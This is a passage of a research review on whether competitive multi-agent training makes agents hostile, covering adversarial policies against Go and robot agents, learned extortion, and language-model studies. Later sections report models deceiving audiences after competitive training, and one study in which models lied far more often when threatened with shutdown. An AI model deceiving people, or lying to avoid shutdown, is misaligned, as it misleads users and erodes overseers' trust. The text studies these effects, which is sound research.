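Similar studies use other kinds of group. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) labeled each agent with a model family, sometimes falsely, so the researchers could attribute the effect to the label in the prompt rather than to real differences between models. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) defines an agent's group by how similar its assigned persona is to another agent's. Because similarity is not arbitrary, a preference for the similar agent need not come from group membership itself. *When Agents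 See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) has agents allocate resources with humans as the other group. Chen's comparison is a reason to be cautious about any such task in which the agent loses nothing by giving.

None of these experiments trained the models through reward in the game. They changed only the input text and left the networks fixed. But the models' tendency to copy a group may not come directly from human writing, because developers also train such models with reinforcement learning before release. Running Chen's scripted histories on one model before and after that stage would help separate the two sources.

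### Reward, scarcity or membership

Reward is the best-supported cause. In Pong, changing only the reward turned two opponents into partners, with no groups and nothing scarce. Scarcity is better understood as changing how much an agent gains from harming a rival than as a competing explanation. An apple earned the same reward in every version of Gathering, but an agent gained more from a rival's absence when apples were scarce.

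The evidence that group membership affects how agents treat opponents is much weaker. Among agents that learned from scratch, membership mattered when it came with a shared reward, and even then they mistreated outsiders only under some payoffs. Among language models, a group label had little effect once giving reduced the agent's own payoff, unless the agent had also seen how the groups behaved. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents treated outsiders better than a simple account based on reward would predict, cooperating with them even though this reduced their own team's payoff in every round.

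These experiments varied the three conditions in different games, with different learning methods. A single version of Gathering could vary all three, using four agents in two pairs. Apples would regrow quickly or slowly, each pair would share rewards or earn them separately, and the agents' colors would either show the pairs or not. If agents with separate rewards still spared those of their own color, group membership would matter apart from reward. If agents with plenty of apples kept firing at the other color, neither scarcity nor reward could explain the harm.

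## Tests with opponents chosen to expose weaknesses

A team that wins nearly all its matches may understand what its opponents are doing, or it may just have habits that beat the opponents it has met. Self-play is a poor way to tell which, because an agent's copies share its habits. Researchers have therefore trained opponents solely to beat one particular agent, or made trained agents play opponents they had not met before. Strong agents have often lost badly. Most of these studies use training to find an agent's weaknesses, but the two professionals who beat the capture-the-flag agents found them by hand, by mapping the agents' routes.

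### A blocker that never stands up

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked agents that control simulated robots in one-against-one games. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner wins by crossing a finish line, and a humanoid blocker wins by stopping it. Other researchers had trained both through self-play for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, rewarding wins and penalizing losses and ties. The new blocker had no access to the runner's network. A policy trained this way to exploit one fixed agent is called an *adversarial policy*, and the agent it attacks is called the *victim*.

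The adversarial blocker learned to drop to the ground in a contorted pose and stay there. The runner then usually fell over too, although nothing had touched it. To find out why, the researchers gave a second version of the runner a fixed, typical starting position for the blocker instead of the blocker's real position.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the runner that can't see it |
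|---|---|---|
| Trained by self-play | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | about 1% |

The blinded runner did worse against an ordinary blocker, as expected, but almost never lost to the adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning through what the runner saw, not by physically blocking it. A runner that understood blocking would have run past an opponent lying on the ground, but this one seems to have learned reactions that work against upright blockers and fail when a blocker lies in certain poses. Unfamiliarity alone did not cause the failure, since blockers that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1% of matches.

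The attack worked better on some victims than on others. In a sumo game, where an agent that falls loses at once, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. In 88% of matches, one victim fell over trying to tackle it. Two other victims differed only in the random start of their training. Adversaries trained against them won 62% and 45% of matches, less often than ordinary opponents did. Four-legged robots were much harder to attack than humanoids. Gleave and colleagues think this is because an adversary with fewer joints controls less of what its victim observes.

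### Go programs and hunting teams

The same method works on much stronger players. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, a Go program far better than any human. The adversaries won by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, without playing Go well. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that amateurs easily defeat these adversaries. The order of strength is therefore circular, since amateurs beat the adversaries, the adversaries beat KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. The attack exploits a weakness that several programs share, as it also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts learned to carry it out too.

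*SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) extended the attack to whole teams. The victims were predators trained to cooperate in catching faster prey. The attacker controlled the prey and saw only part of the game. In the test below, two prey faced three predators, and each prey had a 25% chance of failing to see a given predator.

| How the prey chose their moves | Episodes in which the predators caught them |
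|---|---|
| Fixed rule: straight lines, new direction after a collision | 90% |
| Self-play with other predators | 92% |
| Earlier adversarial method, against these predators | 78% |
| SUB-PLAY, against these predators | 58% |

Prey trained through self-play were no safer from this team than prey using the fixed rule, but prey trained against the team itself were much safer. The prey trained against the team fled to the edge of the map at top speed from different directions. They were not better at escaping in general, since predators that followed a hand-written program caught them in 31% of episodes, compared with 26% for prey using the fixed rule.

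The attack still worked when the prey could not see the predators. These prey couldn't respond to what a predator was doing, so they must have learned a way of moving that this particular team handles badly. An agent can evidently exploit an opponent without observing or understanding it.

### Retraining the victim

An obvious defense is to train the victim against its attacker. When Gleave and colleagues did this, the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to around 10%, but the runner lost its skill against the ordinary blocker. Training against both blockers mostly fixed that. The researchers then trained new adversaries against the improved runners, and these won at least as often as the original had, but by lying where the runner would trip over them. The blockers' reward was always for winning, but they turned to physical interference when confusing the runner no longer worked. Similarly,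 in hide-and-seek, hiders took the seekers' tools only once their forts had stopped protecting them.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to defend Go programs: training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a freshly trained adversary. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the old "cyclic" attack, so the programs had learned to counter particular versions of it but not the general method.

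Teams have been no easier to defend. Five rounds of retraining did not protect the predators in Ma and colleagues' experiments. Switching between several policies made almost no difference if the attacker had practiced against all of them. If it had practiced against only a third of them, switching usually weakened the attack, by up to 43%. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies attacks by agents on neither side, reports that retraining did not stabilize and worsened the victims' ordinary play. In that study, PATROL, a defense designed to bring a player closer to equilibrium, worked only with one victim and one attacker in a zero-sum game, and only if the defender had prior knowledge.

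Results from the simulated robot games are more encouraging. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) trained adversaries that also learned to predict the victim's moves, which made them stronger. Victims that practiced against these adversaries became much more resilient, even to attacks produced by other algorithms. The quality of the practice opponents may therefore matter, although the study did not test any agents against the cyclic attack in Go.

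### Minecraft teams that practiced on themselves

In these attacks, someone else exploits the team. *PillagerBench* (Schipper, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead examines what happens to a team that learns to exploit its own copy. The paper's system, TactiCrafter, uses the language model GPT-4o to direct two players in the building game Minecraft. The model's weights never change, but after each two-minute game the system revises its written tactics, its notes on how the game works and its guess at the other team's plan.

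In Mushroom War, each team harvests mushrooms on its own ground and can destroy the other team's. In Dash & Dine, the teams share farms, score by cooking food and handing it in, and can ruin crops the others need. TactiCrafter played 20 games against itself in each scenario, and every five games the researchers tested it against hand-written opponents. Its average margin against them improved from −8 points to −1.8 after 15 games of Mushroom War, but fell from 3 to −5.2 after 20 games of Dash & Dine.

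Schipper and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. Opponents' plans matter more in Dash & Dine than in Mushroom War, where a team benefits from working faster, so in Dash & Dine tactics tuned to beat a copy of the same team fail against a different one. In a more direct test, they had TactiCrafter play one hand-written opponent five times and then play either the same opponent or a different one.

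| | Own points | Points denied to the opponent | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom War, same opponent | 15.53 | 1.69 | 0.33 |
| Mushroom War, different opponent | 13.95 | −0.71 | −3.65 |
| Dash & Dine, same opponent | 11.12 | 5.91 | 2.73 |
| Dash & Dine, different opponent | 10.32 | 1.94 | −2.04 |

In Dash & Dine, when the opponent changed, the team's own score fell by 0.8 points and its sabotage became about 4 points less effective. Most of what it had learned about a particular opponent was how to hold that opponent back, which supports the overfitting explanation. But the margin also fell by 4 points in Mushroom War, where opponents' plans supposedly matter little, so overfitting doesn't fully explain why self-play helped there. With three repetitions of each experiment, chance may have played a part.

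Some of the sabotage was useless. In one Dash & Dine game, a player destroyed all the potatoes after the other team had harvested as many as it needed. In the next game, the player's team instead targeted the other team's berry bushes, which had just given that team a large lead. The mistake seems to have been bad timing, and we would expect a team trying to win to correct it this way.

Another result looks more like spite. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with o3-mini, the team denied its opponents more points (2.44 against 1.55) but scored far fewer itself (7.91 against 13.05). Schipper and colleagues conclude that it concentrated on sabotage to its own detriment. Deliberately giving up 5.14 points to deny its opponents another 0.89 would be worthwhile only for an agent with spite of strength λ above 5.8. A poor plan is a much more likely explanation. The model was also slow, although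 by the researchers' formula its players stood idle for only about 9 of the 120 seconds.

TactiCrafter also sabotaged its opponents more when it had less information about them. With GPT-4o but without the notes on the other team's plan, it denied 2.32 points and scored 11.83. So a high rate of sabotage is not even good evidence that a team has studied its opponents.

### Extortion

An adaptive opponent can be exploited in a way that a fixed one can't. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1.

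Suppose player A adopts a simple rule for a long series of rounds. If B cooperated last time, A cooperates with probability 3/4, and if B defected, A defects. Ignoring the first round, the averages are:

| B's play | B's average | A's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperates half the time | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Always cooperates | 0.5 | 1.25 |

B does best by always cooperating, even though A then gets two and a half times as much. This is *extortion*, in which A makes cooperation just profitable enough for B to continue and takes most of the gain. Extortion is possible only when both sides can gain, so it can't happen in a strictly zero-sum match. B must also respond to incentives, because A gets nothing from a player that always defects.

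Weis and colleagues showed that agents can learn to extort an adaptive opponent without anyone telling them to. They first trained an agent against randomly generated opponents with fixed rules. It learned to identify its opponent during a 100-round game and switch to the best reply. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to exploit the first agent's adaptability to push it into cooperating on unfair terms.

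When two extortionists trained against each other, each one's pressure made the other more cooperative, but with one of the two learning methods, some pairs later went back to defecting. The researchers also trained agents from scratch, with half the games against another learner and half against random fixed opponents. These agents learned to cooperate with each other. Agents that met only other learners learned to defect, as did agents that were told at the start who their opponent was. Weis and colleagues conclude that agents become adaptable when they have to work out their opponent's strategy, that this makes them vulnerable to extortion, and that mutual extortion then leads to cooperation.

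Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, found a similar combination in DUOS, a learned rule for updating an agent's policy between matches. Against a simple learner in a Prisoner's Dilemma, DUOS cooperated in 16.4% of rounds while the learner cooperated in 92.9%. When the researchers replayed the matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the start, the learner cooperated in only 14.1%. The exploitation therefore depended on how DUOS changed its policy between matches, and not just on its final policy. Against its own copy, DUOS cooperated almost all the time. This is not very surprising, because in training each copy received the average of the two copies' payoffs, which amounts to a team reward.

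### Fixed and varied opponents

In these experiments, agents learned to exploit an opponent whose weakness lasted long enough for them to find it. The runner's policy was frozen, and the adaptive player in the extortion experiment always adapted in the same way. A designer can encourage agents to exploit weaknesses. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that trained against strong players, its own past versions and deliberately flawed players that never changed. The agent could also look back over earlier hands, so it could learn to recognize a flaw during play and adjust to it. The adversaries in Go and the robot games instead had policies trained to exploit one particular victim's flaw.

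Training against varied opponents usually makes an agent's skill less specific to one opponent. In a painting game, *Territory Paint Wars* (2026) found that an agent's results against a random player improved and then collapsed during self-play, but the decline did not show in its win rate against its training partner. Replacing the partner with a random player in 20% of games prevented the collapse. In tic-tac-toe, *MAGE* (2026) compared language agents trained against one opponent with agents trained against several. The agents trained against one opponent did slightly better against a search program, but the agents trained against several adapted faster to a stronger version of it.

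Agents that do better against unfamiliar opponents can do worse against other trained agents. In *ALPHA-KITTEN*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained agents for the card game Exploding Kittens in two ways that differed in one setting. One version had at least a 40% chance of drawing its next opponent from a fixed set, which limited how often it met its own earlier versions. Two language models won 7.3% of their games against these agents and 14.8% against the others. The agents with more fixed opponents also did best against a random player and a hand-written bot, but they had trained against both, so only the language models were unfamiliar opponents. However, in a playoff among 20 trained agents, the agents with more fixed opponents finished 17.7th on average, and the others 14th. Ananda Kumar trained each version from a single random start and offers an explanation that fits the results but that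 the experiment did not test.

The kind of variety among training opponents also affects how agents treat opponents when both sides could gain. Lee and colleagues compared DUOS with SHAPER and M-FOS, two methods whose agents had trained only against simple learners. In Chicken, where two drivers crash unless one swerves, the SHAPER and M-FOS agents mostly drove straight on and did badly against copies of themselves. Lee and colleagues suggest that these agents had mainly learned to exploit their opponents. Simple learners give way under pressure, so training against them would not have taught the agents when to back down.

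### Exploitation without spite

A blocker that makes runners collapse or a player that extorts its partner isn't necessarily hostile. The blocker was rewarded only for winning, and in a zero-sum game a spiteful blocker would have had the same best play. Extortion doesn't reveal spite either. In the example above, an agent with spite λ values extortion at 1.25 − 0.5λ, mutual cooperation at 1 − λ and mutual defection at 0, so it prefers extortion to both at λ = 0 and at every level of spite up to 2.5. Extortion is evidence against strong goodwill, since an agent that gave the other player's payoff a positive weight above 0.5 would rather cooperate.

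An adversary can also lower a partner's score without exploiting a weakness. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes adversaries in a cooperative game that were rewarded in training for a partner's low score. The simplest version stopped collecting coins, which gave every partner a score of zero but exposed no weakness in any of them. The researchers then required the adversary to play in a way that would make sense with some partner. After that change, it learned to exploit its partner's reliance on the two of them moving around each other clockwise. Breaking this convention cut the partner's score from 240 to 4.6.

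DUOS had the highest average score in the Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, although it lost six of its eight pairings. Lee and colleagues point out that beating an opponent by 2.10 to 1.30 is worth less to an agent like DUOS than a tie at 3 points each. An agent with λ above about 0.53 would have preferred the win.

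## Tests outside the game: whether hostility carries over

The adversaries that beat KataGo and the humanoid runner played their victims' own game, where they were still rewarded for winning. No published experiment appears to have put team-trained agents with a former opponent outside a contest. The hide-and-seek agents were alone in their later tasks, and the capture-the-flag agents that played fetch had only a teammate with them. The closest evidence comes from a DeepMind test suite with a different purpose and from studies of language models, most of which measure honesty.

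### Strangers in Melting Pot

Melting Pot tests how trained agents perform with players they have never met. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with 21 games and about 85 test situations. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 games and 250 situations. Researchers can train agents on a game for any length of time. Testers then place some of those agents with unfamiliar bots and allow no further learning. The main score is the average reward of the agents under test, so it does not measure what happens to the bots.

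The suite's team combat includes a version of capture the flag in which players paint the ground with a beam and are harder to knock out when they stand on their own color. One test sets a whole trained team against an unfamiliar one, and another puts a single trained agent among unfamiliar teammates. Both measure whether the agents can still win. The agents that Agapiou and colleagues trained scored close to random in this game, so they are poor subjects for studying hostility toward strangers.

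Some bots from a second combat game, King of the Hill, are more suitable subjects. A team scores by keeping at least 80% of a central area in its own color. For some tests, the designers wanted opponents that would enter the other team's base and shoot players as soon as they reappeared. They trained these bots by replacing the reward for holding the hill with one for hits made while their team held it. The bots attack when their side is already ahead, and we know exactly which reward produced this behavior. It would be interesting to see how they behave in a game without teams.

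In the mixed-motive games, agents can gain from one another. In Coop Mining, a player earns 1 for mining iron alone, but if exactly two players mine the same piece of gold within three time steps, each earns 8. The tests place a trained agent among bots that mine only gold, only iron or both, and measure how much the agent earns. Attacking others can also be the right choice. In one test of an apple-picking game, two bots pick so many apples that the apples stop growing back, and the designers recommend zapping the bots whenever they come too close.

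Nobody moved an agent from the combat games to the mixed-motive ones. Leibo and colleagues trained new agents for every game. They explain that "policies are not transferable between substrates" (a substrate is a game without its players) because what an agent sees and can do may differ between games. This obstacle is practical and small, since most games in the 2022 version show players an image of the same size and use the same six movements. Researchers could therefore build a combat game and a cooperative game with identical controls.

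Melting Pot measures harm to others by the average reward of the unfamiliar bots. Leibo and colleagues found that bots generally earned more beside agents that had shared their rewards in training than beside self-interested ones. But they left the zero-sum games out of this comparison because a good player there harms its opponents by definition, so the measure is missing for agents that trained as opposing teams. *Beyond the high score* (2025) built profiles of cooperative ability for entries to a Melting Pot contest, using scores based on the entrants' own rewards.

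A stranger's low earnings wouldn't prove hostility. In one test of a cooking game, an agent that acted at random scored higher than every trained agent. The random agent stayed out of the skilled bots' way, while the trained agents interfered with them. Those agents had trained only to cook together, so competitive training can't explain the interference.

### Zero-sum self-play and reasoning

A language model is easier to move between tasks, because its input and output are always text. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models by self-play on three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, a tiny form of poker and a simple negotiation. One network played both sides and received a reward only at the end of each game. The researchers then gave the models eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%.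 Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, improved only from 23.9% to 25.9%.

Some habits seemed to carry over better than others. The researchers had GPT-4.1 look for three patterns of reasoning, including working through cases and calculating expected values, in 290 game transcripts and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, the models worked through cases one by one in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. The similar rates for reasoning by cases don't prove transfer, since a model that has never played a game can also reason this way. Still, training on contests evidently did not make the models treat everything as a contest, since they calculated expected values much less often in mathematics, where doing so is less useful.

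The trained models also played Truth and Deception, a game absent from their training, against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The base model won 49.6% of these games, and the model trained on all three games won 84.0%. This gain doesn't show that the model learned to deceive, because a model trained only on tic-tac-toe, which gives no practice in lying, won 79.9%. The same tic-tac-toe training raised the win rate in a dice game from 0.2% to 97.6%. Much of the improvement in both games probably came from learning to take turns properly and answer in the required format.

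*MARSHAL* combined competitive and cooperative games in self-play and likewise reports gains in unfamiliar games and reasoning. Neither set of results shows whether a model that has practiced beating a copy of itself would treat that copy worse afterwards.

### Training to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured something closer to harm. They had two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. During training, a model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the version most of the audience preferred. The other also taught it to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then had GPT-4o look for faults in messages about products,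 candidates and stories the models had not trained on.

| Fault, as a percentage of messages | Model | Before training | Trained on winning messages | Trained on winning messages and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Election disinformation | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populist rhetoric | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
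| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Social media disinformation | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe behavior | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

In nine of the ten rows, the fault became more common under both methods, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception is Llama on social media, where disinformation fell. Every fault apart from populist rhetoric remained below 8%.

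Some of the paper's best-known figures combine results from different models or training methods. The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure means that Llama, trained only on winning messages, beat its untrained version in 56.3% of comparisons. The rise in deception, from 2.28% to 2.60% of messages, came from the other training method. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. The social media figures come from a single model and method.

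El and Zou report a strong correlation between competitive gains and faults such as misrepresentation in eight of ten cases, but the other two suggest that deception was not always needed to win. When Qwen trained on winning sales pitches, misrepresentation rose by more than half, yet its pitches beat the untrained model's in only 50.08% of comparisons. After training, Llama's social media posts won slightly more often and contained less disinformation.

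The models misled their audience, and each message's rival in training was another draft by the same model, so none of this is hostility towards an opponent. Repeatedly asking a model for two drafts and training it on the more appealing one would create the same pressure without any opponent. The tests used new products and candidates but the same kind of contest, so they do not show what the models would do without an audience to win over.

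### Honesty after hidden-role games

He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*. They trained models on three team games in which some players hide which side they are on. In Werewolves, for example, two werewolves secretly choose a player to kill each night, and everyone votes by day on whom to execute. The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate turns from games that stronger models had won, then used reinforcement learning based on wins and losses. The model's win rate in these games rose from 33% to 81%.

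The researchers then tested the model outside the games on AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has a reason to conceal bad news. The model told outright lies in 62% of the conversations before any training, 47% after imitation, and 31% after 240 steps of reinforcement learning. But partial lies, in which the model hid something or answered evasively, rose from 27% to 45% during reinforcement learning. The two kinds of deception together went from 74% to 76% over that stage, and the share of truthful answers did not change significantly.

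The shift matches what the model had learned to do in the games. Between the end of imitation and the last step of reinforcement learning, players hiding their allegiance stated fewer known falsehoods (down from 13% of their speeches to 7%) and more often accused someone they knew to be innocent (up from 22% to 40%). An accusation is harder to disprove than a false claim about the record, so the model seems to have acquired a general preference for deception that is hard to check. Its skill at deceiving was more specific to the opponent it had trained against. When it played the hidden side, its win rate against that opponent rose from 51.9% to 74.4%, but its win rate against an unfamiliar model was 37.5% both before and after 180 steps of reinforcement learning.

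This is good evidence that a model's conduct outside competition can change after competitive training. It doesn't show that competition caused the change, because imitation alone had already reduced outright lying. To isolate the effect of competition, researchers would need a copy of the model trained for just as long on a cooperative game with the same amount of talking. The conversations also gave the model a reason to deceive but didn't include any former opponents, so an agent with no ill will towards anyone could produce the same figures.

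Cooperation has carried over between games too. *You Only Align Once* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to cooperate in the Red-Black Game and then, with no further training, used it in Sugarscape, a simulated economy where agents compete for resources and trade in pairs. Trades among 100 copies of the trained model succeeded 91.5% of the time, compared with 21.6% among 100 untrained copies, though both groups had instructions to exploit the other agents. The effects of competitive training might likewise persist despite an instruction to be kind, but no one has tested this yet.

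### Deception without a learned grudge

Language models can also deceive without being trained to beat an opponent. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had six leading models bid for contracts. Each model knew its true abilities, but the client did not. Even when their instructions did not mention deception, the models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single-round bids. They became better at deceiving when they could rewrite their own instructions after a session, with no change to the underlying networks. With deception allowed, one model's win rate rose from 12% to 56% as its bids became more deceptive. The researchers conclude that deceptive strategies generalize to unfamiliar tasks better than honest ones, but those tasks were also bids, in which deceiving the client still helped.

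A small amount of bad data can have a similar effect. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that making 1% of the training samples misaligned was enough to produce dishonest behavior. Training a model on transcripts of a cutthroat game might make it less honest because the transcripts contain lies. A useful comparison would be a model trained on transcripts of a cooperative game with the same number of lies.

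A model that behaves worse after competing may have learned to please a judge who cannot check facts, copied bad examples, or treated the new situation as another contest. To show hostility, it would have to choose to make another party worse off when it gains nothing by doing so, and none of these studies gave the models that choice.

### Game agents and language models

The analogy between game-trained agents and language models is weak. If a hide-and-seek agent traps a stranger in a corner, the habit must have come from playing, whereas a language model may have picked up its hostility from human writing. *Four Bridges* (2026), which introduces a game in which models deceive without being told to, speculates that models learn the structure of deception from human text and that reinforcement learning then encourages it when it earns reward. If this is right, competition may strengthen an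 existing pattern, which is easier than creating one.

Researchers can also tell a language model that the game is over. A game agent has only its observations, so it has no basis for behaving differently in a new setting that looks like a match. How much a language model responds to such information depends on the model and the stakes. In *Lying to Win* (2026), models never deceived when the instructions contained no threat. Telling them they could lose the game raised the deception rate to 1.28% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.32% for Qwen-3-235B, while threatening to shut them down raised it to 26.72% and 42.00%, respectively. GPT-4o never deceived under any of these instructions. A few words changed the behavior of Gemini and Qwen more than most of the training described above changed behavior, so a test of whether hostility carries over has to keep the wording constant.

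*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) found that language models adapted less well than people when the conditions of an interaction changed. A model told that a contest has ended might therefore acknowledge this and still behave much as before.

### The missing experiment

A decisive test would train the same kind of agent on different versions of one game. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) showed that this is feasible in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play*. They trained language models on Deal or No Deal, a negotiation game whose scoring they could make fully cooperative, strictly competitive or anything in between. They were testing whether self-play improves the models, but the same approach would work for studying hostility.

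Suppose two pairs of game agents gather apples on a shared map. Each player can fire a beam that destroys five apples in another player's basket, or hand apples over. The versions would differ as follows:

- Zero-sum: the pair with more apples at the end gets +1 and the other gets −1.
- Mixed-motive: each pair earns a point for every apple it gathers, and some large apples can be picked only by one player from each pair working together.
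- Solo: each agent gathers apples alone and uses the beam on machines that steal them.

The machines are there so that solo agents learn to aim. Without that skill, they might leave a neighbor alone only because they could not hit it. Agents in the two team versions would keep the same partner and often meet the same opponents, and every player would have its own markings. This would give them the lasting rivals that self-play lacks.

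Researchers would put the agent and a neighbor in separate walled orchards, where neither one's harvest affects the other's. The agent could give up one apple to destroy five of the neighbor's, give up one so that the neighbor gains five, or just pick apples. The neighbor would carry the markings of a former opponent, a former teammate or a stranger. The same simple program would control the neighbor in every case, so that only the markings differed.

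An agent fresh from a zero-sum match would not know that the rules had changed. Each agent should therefore practice first with a mechanical dummy in the neighbor's place, with the agent rewarded only for its own apples, until it stops giving up reward to shoot. If it then started shooting again when it met a former opponent, ignorance of the lost reward could not be the reason. Practice might also remove the habit the researchers were looking for, so they should test some copies of each agent before the practice.

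As with the choice between (3, 3) and (2, 0), the ratio of apples given up to apples destroyed sets the weakest spite the researchers could detect. That was just above λ = 0.2 when giving up one apple destroyed five, and just above 0.05 when it destroyed 20. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) used the 1-to-5 rate with language models, which could give up 6 points to remove 30 from a partner. The partner had failed to share, so this was a test of punishment. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) gave people £0.40 they could spend to reduce other participants' bonuses, with no benefit to anyone. The researchers designed the experiment so that the main motive would be that the others had earned their money undeservedly, by looking up a language model's answers.

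In the orchard, the neighbor should at first do nothing to provoke the agent and should start with the same number of apples. A later round could begin with the neighbor stealing an apple, which would test for vengeful spite. If the agent also accepted a loss to harm a neighbor it had seen steal only from someone else, its behavior would be hard to explain as a personal grudge.

To separate spite from habit, the researchers could switch the beam off and signal this with a light the agents had learned to recognize during practice. An agent that kept firing at a former opponent would be acting out of habit, since the shots no longer did anything. The researchers could also replace the beam with a lever that destroyed the neighbor's apples. If practice with the dummy had taught an agent what the lever did, the agent might pull it out of spite, but wouldn't pull it out of a habit of shooting.

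The researchers would have to repeat the training many times, because thousands of tests of one agent show only what that agent learned. If 10% of solo runs and 50% of zero-sum runs produced harmful agents, about 20 runs of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| No group pays to harm anyone | Hostility does not carry over, at least above the strength that the prices can detect |
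| All groups harm their neighbors equally often | Practice with the beam is responsible, and competition is not |
| Zero-sum agents harm everyone, including former teammates | They have a general habit of shooting, or generalized spite |
| Zero-sum agents harm former opponents and strangers | They treat anyone outside their team as an opponent |
| Zero-sum agents harm only former opponents | Their hostility is specific to a group |
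| Mixed-motive agents do the most harm | Competing for apples matters more than zero-sum scoring |
| Only mixed-motive agents pay to help former opponents | Cooperation carries over, and the other agents are merely self-interested |

The rows about harm could describe either habit or spite. The case for spite would be strong if the agents stopped firing when the beam was off, used the lever instead, and did less harm as harming others meant giving up more. The opposite pattern would point to habit. In that case, the researchers could let the agents resume learning in the orchard and count how many rounds the habit lasted. Agents can change a good deal when they resume learning, as the extortionists that Weis and colleagues trained did.

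A parallel experiment with language models could use Deal or No Deal and the same choices about harming and helping. The researchers would also test each model before training, to account for any spite it had learned from human writing. They would tell half of the models that the negotiation was over and that nothing more depended on it. If only the models that weren't told this accepted a loss to harm a former opponent, they had probably mistaken the test for another round. If a model correctly explained that it had nothing to gain but still accepted such a loss more often than before training, that would be much stronger evidence that hostility had carried over.
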